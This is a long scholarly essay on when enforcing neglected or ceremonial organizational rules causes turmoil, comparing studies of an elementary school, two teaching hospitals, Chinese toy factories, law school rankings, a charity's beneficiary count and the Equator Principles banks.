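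Hallett's *Between Deference and Distinction* (2007) helps to explain why the principal couldn't simply persuade people that her checks were reasonable. Hallett argues that people have to earn deference, by behaving toward others in the way the setting calls for and by having the right cultural capital, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for the knowledge, manners and credentials that a particular setting values. Those who have earned deference can use it to exercise *symbolic power*, the ability to define a situation so that others go along without really considering an alternative.

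A principal with plenty of this credit might announce classroom checks as a way of helping everyone teach better, and most of the staff would see them that way. A newcomer hasn't had time to earn much credit, and enforcing a rule that people have long ignored takes a lot of it. The Costen principal's office gave her the authority to have checks carried out, but not control over what the teachers called them.

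### Inhabited institutionalism and coupling configurations

Hallett developed *inhabited institutionalism* from this and related work, the view that rules and institutional myths take effect through people's interactions. He and Ventresca had proposed the idea in a rereading of Gouldner's book on the gypsum plant, but at Costen he could observe the interactions himself.

The approach addresses a problem in institutional theory. If institutions shape what people want and what they think possible, it is hard to explain how anyone changes one. Many theorists responded by adding exceptional individuals, such as the "institutional entrepreneur" who sees past the existing arrangements and remakes them. In the abstract of their 2021 article (reprinted in OOW's *Member Publication*, a notice from a section of sociologists who study organizations, occupations and work), Hallett and Hawbaker object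 that this brings back the kind of actor the theory was designed to criticize. They propose studying social interaction instead. In *Bringing Society Back in Again*, Hallett and Hawbaker (2019) also criticize the recent "micro" turn in institutional research for often overlooking interaction, even though its researchers claim to look at institutions close up.

Neither the principal nor the accountability movement alone explains what happened at Costen. The principal acted on an idea she hadn't invented, and the teachers' responses to her and to one another determined what that idea meant there.

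Hallett and Hawbaker also describe a *coupling configuration*, which has three elements side by side: the institutional myth, the organization with its official policies, and people's interactions. Each pair has its own link, which may be loose or tight. This gives eight possible configurations, although in reality the links vary by degree. The model replaces the one theorists often use, in which individuals are nested inside organizations and organizations inside institutions, so that influence has to pass through the layers in order.

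In terms of the scheme, the new principal's checks tightened the link between Costen's official policies and what people did together, which had been loose. The link between accountability as an ideal and people's dealings with one another also tightened, because teachers now had to live with accountability and talk about it. But they talked about it as turmoil. Two schools could therefore both have every link tight, while staff regard the arrangement as fair in one and as an attack in the other.

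I think this is the most useful thing in the approach, and also where it is weakest.

The scheme describes how tight the links are but not how people interpret them, so predicting turmoil also requires studying how those people talk.

In *Accountability as an Inhabited Institution*, Hallett and Meanwell applied the approach to 20 congressional hearings from the failed attempt in 2007 to renew No Child Left Behind, the federal law that had made school accountability national policy. Participants identified problems with strict accountability and, in interpreting them, gave the law new meanings, such as "NCLB means children left behind." As at Costen, practical trouble was followed by a collective account of it, this time without a new principal. The resemblance is only modest support, since Hallett was looking for the same process both times.

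### Did enforcement cause the turmoil?

The teachers faced a new principal, her manner and her enforcement of the policies all at once, and any of these could have caused trouble. The titles of Hallett's publications emphasize different parts of the case. His CV, Hallett (2025), lists a 2007 chapter on Costen called *The Leadership Struggle*, a 2009 chapter whose subtitle begins "Policy, Power, and Disruption," and the 2010 article, whose subtitle begins "Recoupling Processes." These accounts are compatible, but someone who has read only the 2010 article could forget that the school is also a case of contested leadership.

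The three explanations lead to different expectations about other schools:

| Main cause | What we should see elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Enforcement | Turmoil follows even when a long-serving, well-liked principal starts to enforce the rules. |
| The principal's manner | The same checks cause little trouble under a principal whom teachers respect. |
| The change of leader | New principals meet turmoil even if they leave existing practices alone. |

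There is some evidence that enforcement itself can do harm. Rooney (2015), in *Teachers' Work in Trying Times*, followed 17 teachers over two school years in two high-poverty urban elementary schools, one with high test results and one with low. Both schools used mandated classroom routines to bring teaching into line with accountability policy. Teachers lost discretion and found the work less rewarding, and their relationships with students and with each other suffered. Rooney attributes these losses to the recoupling. They differ from open conflict with a principal, so her study fits the uncertainty and loss at Costen better than it fits the political dispute.

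A change of leader can also do harm without any enforcement. Meyer, Macmillan and Northfield point out that turnover among principals can seriously affect a school's morale, and that where governments mandate improvement, teachers often have to adapt to new policies and a new principal at once. Costen's teachers had to do both. Still, succession can't be the whole explanation in general, because the gypsum plant had changed managers several times before one of them set off a revolt.

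The principal's manner is the hardest of the three to assess because most of the evidence about it comes from people who were angry with her. The filmed gossip is much better evidence of how teachers saw her than of what she did. Even the name of the episode comes from one side, and an administrator might well have called the same months a necessary correction.

The causes may have had different effects. Enforcement would have produced the uncertainty by disrupting the routines. The principal's manner and newness would have affected whether the uncertainty turned into a dispute, because teachers have little reason yet to trust a newcomer's reassurances and she is an obvious person to blame. This explanation fits what Hallett and his colleagues describe, though one school can't confirm it. A study of trusted principals who began to enforce neglected rules could test it. If this explanation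 is right, their teachers should go through a period of confusion and mostly come out of it without a fight.

Hallett and Hawbaker would probably resist naming a main cause. They cite Blumer's argument that even industrialization was "neutral," meaning that it did not determine what followed socially. By that argument, enforcement set off the turmoil at Costen, but the dealings between the teachers and the principal decided the outcome. That seems right up to a point, but some rules are easier to resent than others, and a policy built on surveillance and punishment is easy to interpret unfavorably. Treating enforcement as neutral could also let the designers of a bad rule blame the staff's reaction to it.

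Two years of observation can still settle some questions inside a single school. A researcher can find out whether the complaints began before or after particular checks, whether teachers whose work the principal left alone complained as much as the rest, and whether the grievances were about accountability or unrelated slights. Such observation is well suited to showing how enforcement turned into turmoil, but it can't show how often that happens or what the same teachers would have done under a different principal. Researchers also can't tell from the teachers' distress whether students were better or worse off, since lessons can improve while the staff are miserable.

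## When enforcement causes turmoil and when it does not

Hallett observed turmoil in one school under one principal. Other researchers have studied what happened when rules tightened in hospitals, toy factories, law schools, a government agency and other elementary schools, and only some found similar turmoil. A few of these cases fit the definition of recoupling only loosely, because the rule was new or came from outside the organization. The cases are still the best guide to when people fight over enforcement and when they go along with it.

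### The same rule in two hospitals

American surgical residents, doctors training on the job after medical school, used to work 100 to 120 hours a week. From July 2003, the body that accredits their programs limited them to 80. Kellogg (2009), in *Operating Room*, compared two teaching hospitals that she calls Advent and Bayshore. They were in the same region, had similar numbers of surgeons and residents, and both changed their schedules early, in July 2002. Kellogg studied them from three months before the change until a year after it.

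Interns, the first-year residents, worked the longest hours. They stayed until about 9 p.m. to finish routine tasks such as admission paperwork, and came back at 4 a.m. to collect patient data for morning rounds. Before going home, they told the resident on call about very sick patients but handed over no routine work. Both hospitals then added a "night float" team of residents who worked overnight, and required interns to hand over whatever they had not finished by 6 p.m. This went against surgical custom, under which surgeons were supposed to finish their own work and juniors were not supposed to ask seniors for anything.

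Enforcing the limit on hours was not recoupling, because the limit was new. Enforcing the handoff requirement comes closer. Interns tried handoffs very briefly and stopped when they met hostility, and for months the requirement remained official but had no effect on anyone's evening work. The directors of surgery did not ask for time sheets, because the accrediting body could then have demanded to see them.

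Residents who opposed handoffs gave interesting cases to interns who stayed late, and gossiped to the staff surgeons about interns who didn't. They argued that patients were safest with one doctor who knew everything about them, and that interns should pay their dues. The directors, who feared losing accreditation, and the interns supported handoffs. So did a fair number of older residents, including many of the women and men who did not care for the "iron man" image of the surgeon.

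About five months in, the directors at both hospitals repeated that night floats had to accept work from interns. Interns started handing it over again, but hostile night floats claimed to forget to do it. Patients reached the morning without the tests they needed for surgery, and each side blamed the other. At Bayshore, the rule's supporters gave up. At Advent, they kept going until the staff surgeons, whose operating schedules were suffering, agreed to replace the rotating seniors on the night team with an intern, which took ten and a half months.

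Kellogg tracked 101 sign-outs, the meetings at which one shift reports to the next. Before the change, no interns at either hospital handed over routine work. Once things had settled, Advent's interns handed it over in 91 percent of 35 sign-outs, and Bayshore's in none of 30. An Advent intern told her that he no longer felt he was asking for a favor: "I'm just sticking by the rules." Chiefs and seniors at Bayshore ended up working about 80 hours a week, and interns about 100.

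#### Why one hospital changed

Kellogg attributes the difference to afternoon rounds, a daily meeting. Advent's teams held theirs in private, and the chief resident, the senior, the intern and usually the night float attended. The hospital had assigned residents to teams at random before the year began, so in some months a team happened to contain only supporters of the change. Those teams used rounds to settle practical questions. For example, they agreed that when a night float was too busy to write the progress notes, the intern could write them later in the day.

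Bayshore's teams met in the residents' lounge, where other people were using the computers, and often only one senior colleague joined the intern. When a night float there failed to finish the notes, the intern blamed himself.

Advent also had the more prestigious program, which could explain its openness to change. Kellogg replies that Advent's supporters tried the new practice only on teams without opponents, which general openness would not predict. That is a good answer, but it is based on only two hospitals. She also could not see whether the handoffs at Advent lasted, because the staff surgeons gave in only about six weeks before her observation ended.

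In *Challenging Operations*, Kellogg later described a third hospital, Calhoun, where the reform faltered even though supporters organized. Two of the three hospitals in the book failed to make the change. Organizing across ranks may be necessary when the opposition is this strong, but it isn't enough.

#### Who paid for the change

Another part of the program went through easily at both hospitals. Residents of every rank had been on call two nights a week, and the night float team cut this to about once a month. Everyone gained, and residents were already used to swapping call nights. In the same month, the same people fought over the handoffs, which moved low-status work from interns to seniors. This is unusually clean evidence that it matters who bears the burden of a change, because the hospital, managers and timing were the same for both parts.

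People do not always support a rule that benefits them. Kellogg told MIT News that many trainees did not want shorter hours, even though they often fell asleep while she was observing them. They had accepted their superiors' view that long hours make good surgeons.

Bayshore was also calm by the end of the year, because nobody was trying to enforce the rule any more. A visitor who asked about conflict then would have heard much the same as at a hospital where the change had succeeded. A study of turmoil therefore has to record what happened to the rule as well as how people got along.

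### When outsiders do the checking

The accrediting body left the checking to the hospitals. Retailers that buy from Chinese factories have tried to check their suppliers themselves, using codes of conduct that set labor standards. Egels-Zandén (2014), in *Revisiting Supplier Compliance with MNC Codes of Conduct*, studied toy factories in Guangdong that supplied Swedish retailers. Local interviewers talked to workers anonymously outside the gates, without warning the factories. They covered nine factories in 2004 and returned to four of them in 2009, with more than 100 interviews each time.

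Egels-Zandén checked the four factories against eight standards that were in both the retailers' codes and Chinese law. The factories had 21 violations out of a possible 32 in 2004 and 6 in 2009. By then all four paid the minimum wage, paid properly for overtime and gave workers at least one day off a week. In 2004 three of them had paid less than the minimum wage.

Two of the four factories still failed to provide the required insurance, and all four broke the limit on working hours in the months before Christmas. The usual peak-season week had fallen to between 63 and 76 hours, from 80 to 100. Managers said that buyers changed delivery dates, fined them for lateness and put delivery first when it clashed with the code. The rule on hours stayed loose because the buyers who demanded it also made delivery demands that were incompatible with it.

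#### Why the factories changed

Several things had changed between the two visits:

- The retailers audited more, and one of them doubled its auditing staff.
- An industry body had started a joint inspection program, which certified all four factories.
- China had tightened its labor law.
- Buyers often punished a factory more severely for deceiving auditors than for breaking the code.
- Labor had become scarce. One factory with 700 employees was losing about ten a day, so it had reason to treat workers better whatever the code required.

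Egels-Zandén calls the effect of such unrelated trends "accidental" recoupling. With four factories and so many simultaneous changes, nobody can say how much the codes contributed.

The workers mostly gained, and the managers complained that they bore the cost while buyers pushed prices down. Egels-Zandén measured compliance, not relations inside the factories, so his results can't rule out conflict there. Managers resisted by manipulating the evidence. In 2004 three of the four factories coached workers on what to tell auditors, and in 2009 one did. But a factory that had been honest in 2004 was forging time cards by 2009 to hide overtime, and another had begun letting workers take piecework home at night. One factory reported the organization that did the interviews to the Chinese authorities, who searched its office and threatened to close it.

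#### A magazine that ranks law schools

Through its ranking, the magazine U.S. News & World Report has more influence over American law schools than many regulators have over the organizations they oversee. No school wrote the ranking as a rule, so it is a borderline case for this report. In *The Discipline of Rankings*, Sauder and Espeland (2009) ask why law schools could not keep the ranking at a distance. Meyer and Rowan's account of how organizations treat outside demands suggests that the schools might have reported good numbers and carried on teaching law as before.

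Sauder and Espeland's answer draws on Michel Foucault's account of discipline, particularly surveillance and normalization. Under surveillance, people at a school know that outsiders can always see its numbers. Normalization puts every school on the same scale, so a school with unusual aims looks like a worse version of the top school. Sauder and Espeland call these means of discipline both coercive and seductive, since a falling rank hurts and a rising one is very pleasant. People inside the schools come to judge their own work by the numbers, which leaves no one to keep the ranking from influencing it.

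The schools resisted, mostly by what Sauder and Espeland call gaming, manipulating the figures without improving what they are meant to measure. *Foucauldian View of Law School Rankings* (2009), a post on the legal blog Balkinization, reproduces a passage in which they describe schools that encouraged weak candidates to apply in order to reject more people. The magazine responded with more explicit rules and closer monitoring, so the schools' resistance increased the ranking's control over them.

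Costen's teachers could complain about a principal who had to work with them every day, whereas the magazine did not need any particular school's goodwill. This probably helps explain why people tend to resist distant enforcers by manipulating the data they report, as the toy factories did.

### When the rule has its own staff

In the cases so far, the pressure fell on people who already worked another way. Sometimes an organization hires people whose job centers on the rule, and they close the gap between rule and practice from inside.

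András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) is about a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency adopted a formal budgeting procedure under outside pressure, but its leaders disliked the thinking behind it and went on allocating money much as before. They still needed staff who could operate the procedure, and the newcomers took it seriously. As the newcomers grew in number and influence, the agency began using the procedure to decide its budgets.

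Turnover of this kind can greatly reduce the need for persuasion, because newcomers have no old arrangement to defend and see nothing strange in following the procedure they were hired to run. Longer-serving staff may still lose out, and may mind a great deal, but they are disagreeing with a growing group of colleagues rather than fighting a single order from above.

Egels-Zandén summarizes a 1998 study by Erin Kelly and Frank Dobbin that describes a similar pattern among American employers. The employers responded to antidiscrimination law with measures that were largely for show. When federal enforcement became stronger, they hired specialists, who gradually put those measures into practice.

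The slowest case concerns enterprise risk management, a set of structures and tools meant to let a company manage all its risks in one system. Earlier researchers had argued that working versions of it never match the model the profession promotes. Jemaa (2022), in *Recoupling Work Beyond COSO*, followed one organization over a long period and found that its risk experts brought the two together. (COSO publishes a well-known risk management framework.) The experts worked on the gaps between policy and practice and between policy and goal.

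Jemaa sorts the experts' work into discursive, material and relational work, which roughly means arguing for the system, building tools for it and dealing with the people it affected. The outside model also changed during this time. Experts active in both the organization and the wider profession linked each new version to the previous one, so the organization did not have to start again each time.

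The risk experts and the agency's new staff both had a professional interest in the rule and the time to adapt it, whereas a principal enforcing accountability has many other things to do. But Jemaa's study follows the people who did the recoupling, so a manager who thought the system a nuisance would probably be less prominent in it than a resentful teacher was in Hallett's.

### Schools where teachers did not revolt

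Other schools are the closest comparison with Costen, because the rule and the occupation are nearly the same. *Organizational Routines as Coupling Mechanisms* (Spillane, Parise and Sherer, 2011) examines how school leaders responded as government regulation focused increasingly on teaching itself. The leaders relied on organizational routines, which are procedures that several people repeat in much the same way, such as a regular meeting to review test results. An earlier version of the study, *Coupling Administrative Practice with the Technical Core and External Regulation*, by Spillane, Mesler and colleagues, compares what leaders said the routines were for with how the routines ran. Leaders meant the routines to tie their own work to both regulation and teaching, but in practice the routines did so selectively, covering some aspects of teaching and not others.

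A routine could cause less conflict than an inspection. It happens every week whether or not anyone has done something wrong, so a teacher needn't take it as a sign of distrust. It also gives people a chance to ask what the policy means for an upcoming lesson. Leaders still had to win people over. *Negotiating Policy Meanings in School Administrative Practice*, from the same line of research, describes formal meetings in which leaders used their authority but also appealed to teachers as fellow members of a group and to their sense of moral worth.

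Teachers at Rooney's two elementary schools lost discretion without openly revolting, so calm is not necessarily a sign of success. The detailed mandated routines covered the pace of the curriculum, a short "Do Now" task, measurable lesson objectives and even the appearance of the classroom. Rooney describes the reform as substantive at one school and largely symbolic at the other, and the routines were more intense and pervasive in one than in the other. But at both schools, they made lessons more alike in form and content.

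Rooney also found that teachers had too little time to connect with students or with one another. This may partly explain why their unhappiness did not turn into a dispute like Costen's, since teachers need time together to form a shared account of what has gone wrong and who is to blame. If this is right, a strict enough schedule could suppress conflict by leaving teachers too little time to talk to one another.

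### The cases side by side

| Setting | Rule | Who enforced it | Data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costen Elementary (Hallett) | Accountability policies | New principal | Two years of observation, filmed meetings | Turmoil |
| Advent hospital (Kellogg) | Interns hand over routine work | Directors and sympathetic residents | 15 months of observation, 55 sign-outs | Open conflict, then adoption |
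| Bayshore hospital (Kellogg) | The same | The same | 15 months of observation, 46 sign-outs | Open conflict, then the old practice |
| Four Chinese toy factories (Egels-Zandén) | Eight labor standards | Retailers, industry auditors, the state | Over 100 worker interviews in 2004 and again in 2009 | All four met six standards, with some deception of auditors |
| US law schools (Sauder and Espeland) | Magazine rankings | The magazine, then the schools themselves | Case study of law schools | Rankings shaped the schools' work, with gaming |
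| Post-communist agency (Tilcsik) | Formal budgeting procedure | New staff | Case study over time | Ritual procedure became the real one |
| One organization's risk management (Jemaa) | Enterprise risk management model | Risk experts | Case study over time | Both gaps closed |
| US schools (Spillane and colleagues) | Government regulation of teaching | School leaders, through routines | Leaders' stated aims and the routines in use | Selective tightening, much persuasion |
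| Two urban elementary schools (Rooney) | Accountability policies | School leaders, through mandated routines | 17 teachers over two years | Lost discretion and weaker relationships |

The table suggests that open conflict is more likely when:

- the people who have to change their work lose by the rule;
- they don't share its aim, or don't believe that the rule serves it;
- the demand reaches them through someone they deal with every day;
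- the rule takes hold faster than they can rearrange the work;
- they have nowhere to work out what it means in awkward cases.

Of these conditions, the one about who loses has the strongest support, which comes from the contrast between call nights and handoffs in Kellogg's hospitals. That condition isn't sufficient by itself, since Rooney's teachers lost a good deal without an open fight.

The condition about shared aims is hard to assess. Everyone at Advent wanted patients to be safe, but they disagreed about whether handoffs were dangerous. Several opponents changed their minds after enforcement began. One chief who had worried about patients decided that handoffs were fine because people were so conscientious. Agreement seems to have followed the new practice, so a manager who waited for consensus before enforcing the rule might have waited a long time. In the agency and the risk management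 case, the believers were there before enforcement began because the organization had hired them for that purpose.

The source of a demand seems to matter mainly through who delivers it. A national body set the 80-hour limit, but an intern had to deal with a tired senior who did not want the intern's paperwork, so the fight was between colleagues. Law schools and toy factories answered to outsiders, and their resistance was quieter and less honest. An organization that hands enforcement to a remote auditor could therefore have less visible conflict but get worse information.

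The evidence on pace is weak. Slow changes look calmer in the table, but they were also the ones in which new staff arrived, labor markets shifted or outside models evolved. Researchers who visit twice in five years can easily miss a bad six months in between. A change may also have been slow because people resisted it, as at Advent.

In the one study that tested it, having a place to work out a rule's meaning did not prevent conflict. Advent's private meetings let supporters settle awkward cases among themselves, which gave them the confidence to keep up a fight that Bayshore's supporters abandoned. Costen's teachers also met regularly, and used some of their meetings to criticize the principal. A meeting can help a rule take hold if it includes everyone whose work has to change. The Advent case doesn't show whether such a meeting also calms people who object, because Advent's teams did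 not attempt the new practice in meetings where opponents were present.

### How often turmoil follows

Nobody knows how often enforcing a neglected rule leads to turmoil. Researchers mostly wrote up these cases because something notable had happened in them. They are unlikely to study a manager who starts to enforce the expenses policy, hears some grumbling and gets her way within a month, or one who gives up after a week. The published cases therefore probably exaggerate both how dramatic recoupling is and how often it succeeds.

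The larger samples measure compliance rather than turmoil. Kellogg cites a national study in which interns kept to the 80-hour limit in only 33 percent of general surgery programs during its first year. Egels-Zandén cites an analysis by Richard Locke and colleagues of 800 Nike suppliers in 51 countries, in which only about 20 percent improved their compliance over time and 36 percent got worse. The ratings were Nike's own, and company audits are not very reliable. Still, both figures suggest that when outsiders demand compliance with a rule, the most common result may be little change.

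Selection also affects the individual cases. The Swedish retailers had picked the toy factories as their best, and the four that Egels-Zandén could revisit five years later all still supplied at least one of the retailers. He says that their improvement does not show that Chinese suppliers in general comply.

Some of the apparent difference between the cases with turmoil and those without is probably also due to method. Hallett listened to teachers talk and found turmoil, but someone checking Costen against a list of accountability policies might have recorded a successful implementation. Egels-Zandén used a checklist, and might have found something quite different if his interviewers had spent two years listening to workers in a factory canteen.

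More recent work has not solved the problem. *Literature review on the effectiveness of supplier codes of conduct*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis printed in January 2025, collects the factors that researchers have linked to decoupling and recoupling in supply chains, and still treats measuring compliance as a fundamental challenge. Measuring both compliance and conflict would be harder. A useful study would start from the decision to enforce. For instance, it could follow every hospital in a region after an accrediting body announces that it will check a neglected rule. Researchers could then count grievances, resignations and abandoned attempts at enforcement alongside compliance, including in hospitals where little happened.

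## Taking a ceremonial rule seriously without being told to

In most of the cases so far, somebody wanted the rule to govern the work. For example, a principal checked on teachers, or an agency hired budget staff who believed in the procedure. But a ceremonial rule can also take hold when nobody enforces it. Staff may wrongly think their managers want a rule followed, or an organization may make a public promise and find it increasingly hard not to act on it.

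### A charity that counted toilets

*The accidental implementation of an institutional ritual* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2018) describes an international charity whose staff carried out a ritual in earnest by mistake. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, their 2024 article in the *Academy of Management Perspectives*, gives a fuller account and calls the charity TDO.

TDO ran projects on energy, food, water and poverty in Southeast Asia. When people in donor countries grew more worried about how charities managed aid money, TDO's British head office responded with a new metric, the number of people its work had reached. The director there told the researchers that the figures were meant to give supporters a sense of the scale of the work, and said "that's the only reason we have ever presented them."

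The Asian office began to plan its projects around the count of beneficiaries. It had been good at small, inventive pilot projects designed for a particular place, but external consultants found that it was now repeating existing projects to add a few thousand beneficiaries. It also avoided advocacy, because the people who gain from it are hard to count and the gains take years to appear. In its health work, the number of toilets went up, but there was hardly any evidence that people became healthier. The director for Asian operations called this a success story "in the books" but said he and his colleagues saw it as a failure. This was means-ends decoupling that head office had apparently never asked for. The British director was frustrated that some people thought the count was "the most important thing."

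The evidence that the director meant the count only for show is mostly his own word, given after the metric had done its damage and he had reason to disown it. The 2018 paper says the charity faced no institutional pressures, which seems too strong, since donors' worries pushed it to produce a figure. If the director is right, the charity was under no pressure to plan by that figure, but even that is uncertain. One explanation the researchers quote for avoiding advocacy is that its effects appear "well beyond the strategic period," which suggests that the count had entered the charity's plans. If so, the managers in Asia had some reason to think it mattered.

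### Why the staff went along

Ramoglou and his colleagues give two reasons why staff might take a ceremonial rule seriously without being told to. They may not notice that the demand is symbolic, meaning that whoever makes it doesn't expect them to act on it. Or they may believe the myth behind the ritual, in this case that counting is a more scientific way to run a charity, and follow the rule because they think it is the better way to work.

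Head office could clear up a misunderstanding by speaking frankly, but this would do less to change the minds of believers, who might just decide that head office was cynical. At TDO, misunderstanding seems to have mattered more than belief. Several managers in the Asian office could hardly believe that they had to take such a poor metric seriously, and they applied it because they didn't know that the British director had much the same opinion of it. Ramoglou and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in American law schools, where administrators may have thought the magazine rankings stupid without knowing that their deans agreed.

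These misunderstandings are easy to make because the wording of a demand doesn't settle how seriously to take it. Ramoglou and colleagues list four things a manager could mean by "it is imperative that we must perform well in this metric."

| Reading | Does the manager believe in the metric? | What does the manager expect staff to do? |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Yes | Carry it out |
| Indifferent | Perhaps | Whatever they like |
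| Cynical | No | Carry it out |
| Strategic | No | Adopt it on paper and leave the work alone |

Staff need to know whether their manager expects them to act on the metric, but not whether the manager believes in it, because a believer and a cynic want the same thing from them.

Ramoglou and colleagues think the strategic reading is usually correct. They argue that since theorists have long assumed that organizations see through the myths they adopt, there is no reason to think the people who promote those myths are more naive. This is a fair point about what policymakers are able to see, but it is not evidence of how many of them see it, and Ramoglou and colleagues accept that theory can't answer that factual question.

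### Banks that talked themselves into it

Outsiders with no authority over an organization can also hold it to a rule it has publicly promised to follow. In the early 2000s, campaign groups targeted four banks, ABN AMRO, Barclays, Citigroup and WestLB, over the harm done by projects they financed, such as logging and palm oil production. In June 2003, those four and six others launched the Equator Principles, ten voluntary principles for judging the social and environmental risks of large projects such as dams, mines and power plants. By May 2012, 77 institutions had signed.

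One campaigner said that a bank could sign just by issuing a press release. Some banks then avoided applying the Principles by putting projects in a lower risk class, or by restructuring loans as corporate finance, which the Principles didn't cover. A banker recalled that another signatory was surprised to hear it needed to train its project finance staff about the environment.

Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, studied what people said about the Principles, using 42 interviews with bankers, campaigners and other observers and coding more than 750 public documents from 2003 to 2010. At first the banks mostly told a success story about how far the Principles had spread. Campaigners replied that banks had signed because it required little of them, and that lending had hardly changed. From about 2007 the banks increasingly took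 up their critics' themes, talking about training, reporting and putting the Principles into practice. Some said they might extend the Principles to other kinds of lending.

Haack and colleagues call this *moral entrapment*. Once a bank has said that it cares about the environment, it can't easily dismiss someone who asks what it has done. It answers with a promise, which gives its critics something more specific to ask about next time. The bank gradually becomes committed without anyone having decided that it should.

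Signing also meant that the banks had employees whose job was to apply the Principles. Haack and colleagues heard several versions of what they call the Trojan horse story, in which these employees use the Principles to bring campaigners' demands into the bank and press them on colleagues who care mainly about profit. One such employee said that the banks do follow the campaigners' demands "with a certain time lag," and that bankers had accepted a degree of openness they had once called impossible. Banks that had refused to sign evidently thought signing had real consequences, since they told the researchers that the Principles "may get out of control."

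Haack and colleagues had no direct evidence of what changed inside any individual bank, and they could not tell whether the criticism caused the banks to talk differently. The Trojan horse story comes almost entirely from the interviews and appears only twice in the documents. In the general and trade press, 65 percent of coverage of the Principles was negative in 2004, compared with 31 percent in 2010. That could mean that the banks were behaving better, or that they had learned to talk like their critics.

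#### Aspirational talk

In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, a paper on corporate social responsibility (CSR), Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) made a more general case for *aspirational talk*, in which an organization describes itself in terms that its practice does not yet live up to. They argue that the gap isn't necessarily bad and can stimulate improvement.

*Talk-action Dynamics* (2021) examines the step from talk to action using the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts. Some statements accomplish something just by being spoken, as when a priest pronounces a couple married. Similarly, a company that announces it will be carbon neutral by 2030 has made a promise. But what follows depends on how other people respond to the promise, which the company can't control.

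The organization theorist Nils Brunsson holds nearly the opposite view, that talk can take the place of action. If an organization sets up a council for gender equality, everyone feels reassured and the organization can put off dealing with the problem. In *Timely Hypocrisy?* (2020), Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen concede that this happens. Hershey, Mars, Nestlé and other chocolate makers declared their support for ending child slavery, while child labor continued to keep West African cocoa cheap. But the paper also cites a study of Shell, whose talk about sustainable development drew it into discussions with its critics and eventually led it to change what it did.

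In their view, talk leads to action when people inside and outside the organization take it seriously and demand that something follow. This makes the theory hard to refute, since anyone can blame a broken promise on too little pressure. The theory does fit the banks, because the campaign groups founded a network called BankTrack in 2004 to monitor them. Haack and colleagues even suggest that the loose conditions for signing may have helped, since stricter ones might have kept the Principles to a small group of banks.

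People who work in corporate responsibility tend to agree that talk matters. Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this* summarizes Lisa Koep's interviews with such professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, one of whom called public statements a "commitment device." They may well be right, but they have an interest in thinking so. A company can also lose its employees' goodwill through talk. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, a study of an award-winning cosmetics company, found that high ambitions raised employees' moral expectations, so they could come to see the company as hypocritical when its actions fell short.

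### The case for keeping rituals out of the work

Haack and colleagues hope that a ceremony will turn into practice. Ramoglou and colleagues treat the same development at TDO as an accident that managers should have prevented. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Organizations need the support of outsiders, who expect to see certain practices, such as performance figures.
2. Adopting such a practice on paper can be enough to win that support.
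3. Some of these practices rest on a myth, such as the belief that numbers give an objective picture of complicated work, and they do harm when people organize their work around them.
4. The wording of an instruction doesn't reveal that it is only for show, so some people will carry it out in earnest.
5. Whoever introduces such a practice should therefore see to it that staff do not.

Ramoglou and colleagues recommend doing this openly where staff may not share the unspoken understanding. Managers should explain that the organization is adopting the practice because outsiders respect it. They should also tell staff not to organize their work around it, and explain what could go wrong if they did. Appraisals should not depend narrowly on the metric. Ramoglou and colleagues compare the explanation to a doctor's warning about side effects, and suggest showing staff television dramas such as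 *The Wire*, in which police officers chase minor offenders to improve their figures.

The claim that adopting a rule on paper is enough may hold less often than it used to. Ramoglou and colleagues accept that outside pressure is growing, and a donor who audits projects will want more than a figure in the annual report. TDO is a good example of a ceremonial rule doing harm when people carry it out, but other rules do good when carried out, and an organization practiced at keeping rituals away from its work could keep those rules away from it too.

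The most serious objection is that this is a defense of deception. A charity that tells its staff that a number means little, while presenting it to donors as proof of good management, is misleading the donors. Ramoglou and colleagues deny that they are endorsing hypocrisy. First, they exclude rules that express ethical commitments, such as respect for people and the environment, which they say organizations must endorse on moral grounds. Second, they want organizations not to overstate what a number measures. For example, a university can say that it came first in a ranking that counted certain things without claiming to be the best university.

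The advice about numbers is good but limited. Telling donors only how many people TDO's projects reached gives them accurate information. But a figure presented so modestly may impress them less, and it was adopted to impress outsiders.

The exclusion of ethical rules is harder to apply. People who ask how a charity spends their money are making an ethical demand too, and the beneficiary count was the charity's response to it. Schwimmer's book *Inspire Responsibly* may offer a better test, calling aspirational talk irresponsible when the expectations it creates lead to illegitimate harm to employees or others involved. By that test, TDO's count caused little harm as a figure for supporters, but TDO's intended beneficiaries lost out when the Asian office started to plan by it. A factory's safety policy would fail the test if workers relied on protection they didn't have.

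The advice to be open is also in tension with the explanation for silence. Ramoglou and colleagues say policymakers stay silent because of what they could lose by speaking, but then recommend speaking on the assumption that it shouldn't threaten their legitimacy. Perhaps it shouldn't, but a donor who found a memo telling staff to ignore the charity's main published figure would probably not give the charity credit for being candid.

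### How a newcomer recognizes a rule kept for show

A ceremonial rule usually reads like any other, so newcomers have to recognize it from how people behave. A new employee hears senior colleagues praise a metric in public, then sees them ignore it in their work without consequence. Ramoglou and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that people understand words through shared, unstated practices. Colleagues in one profession or region may share practices that staff on another continent don't. Head office can easily overlook this difference because its own staff find the understanding obvious.

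People can also infer what a superior wants from what the superior leaves out. INSEAD Knowledge's *Ambiguous leadership undermines compliance* gives the example of local governments in China. The central government told them that corporate responsibility was important, and later that GDP growth was "not the only target." The local governments took this to mean that growth was still very important.

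Seeing that people ignore a rule isn't enough to show that it is ceremonial. Staff may neglect a hospital's hand-washing rule because supervisors are too busy to check, while the managers badly want them to follow it. A newcomer would also need to know:

- whom the rule is supposed to satisfy;
- whether pay, promotion or funding depends on it;
- what happened to people who ignored it, and to people who applied it in full;
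- when it becomes serious, as the no-smoking rule at Gouldner's gypsum plant did whenever the safety inspector came.

Asking a manager whether a rule is meant seriously doesn't help much, because the manager has to confirm the rule or admit that it is for show, and confirming it is safer. The newcomer then has better grounds than before for applying it as written. Applying it is also the more cautious choice, because ignoring a safety rule that managers meant could injure someone, while applying a pointless rule often wastes only some time. A sensible newcomer will therefore lean toward applying rules, and the managers in TDO's Asian office may have reasoned in a similar way.

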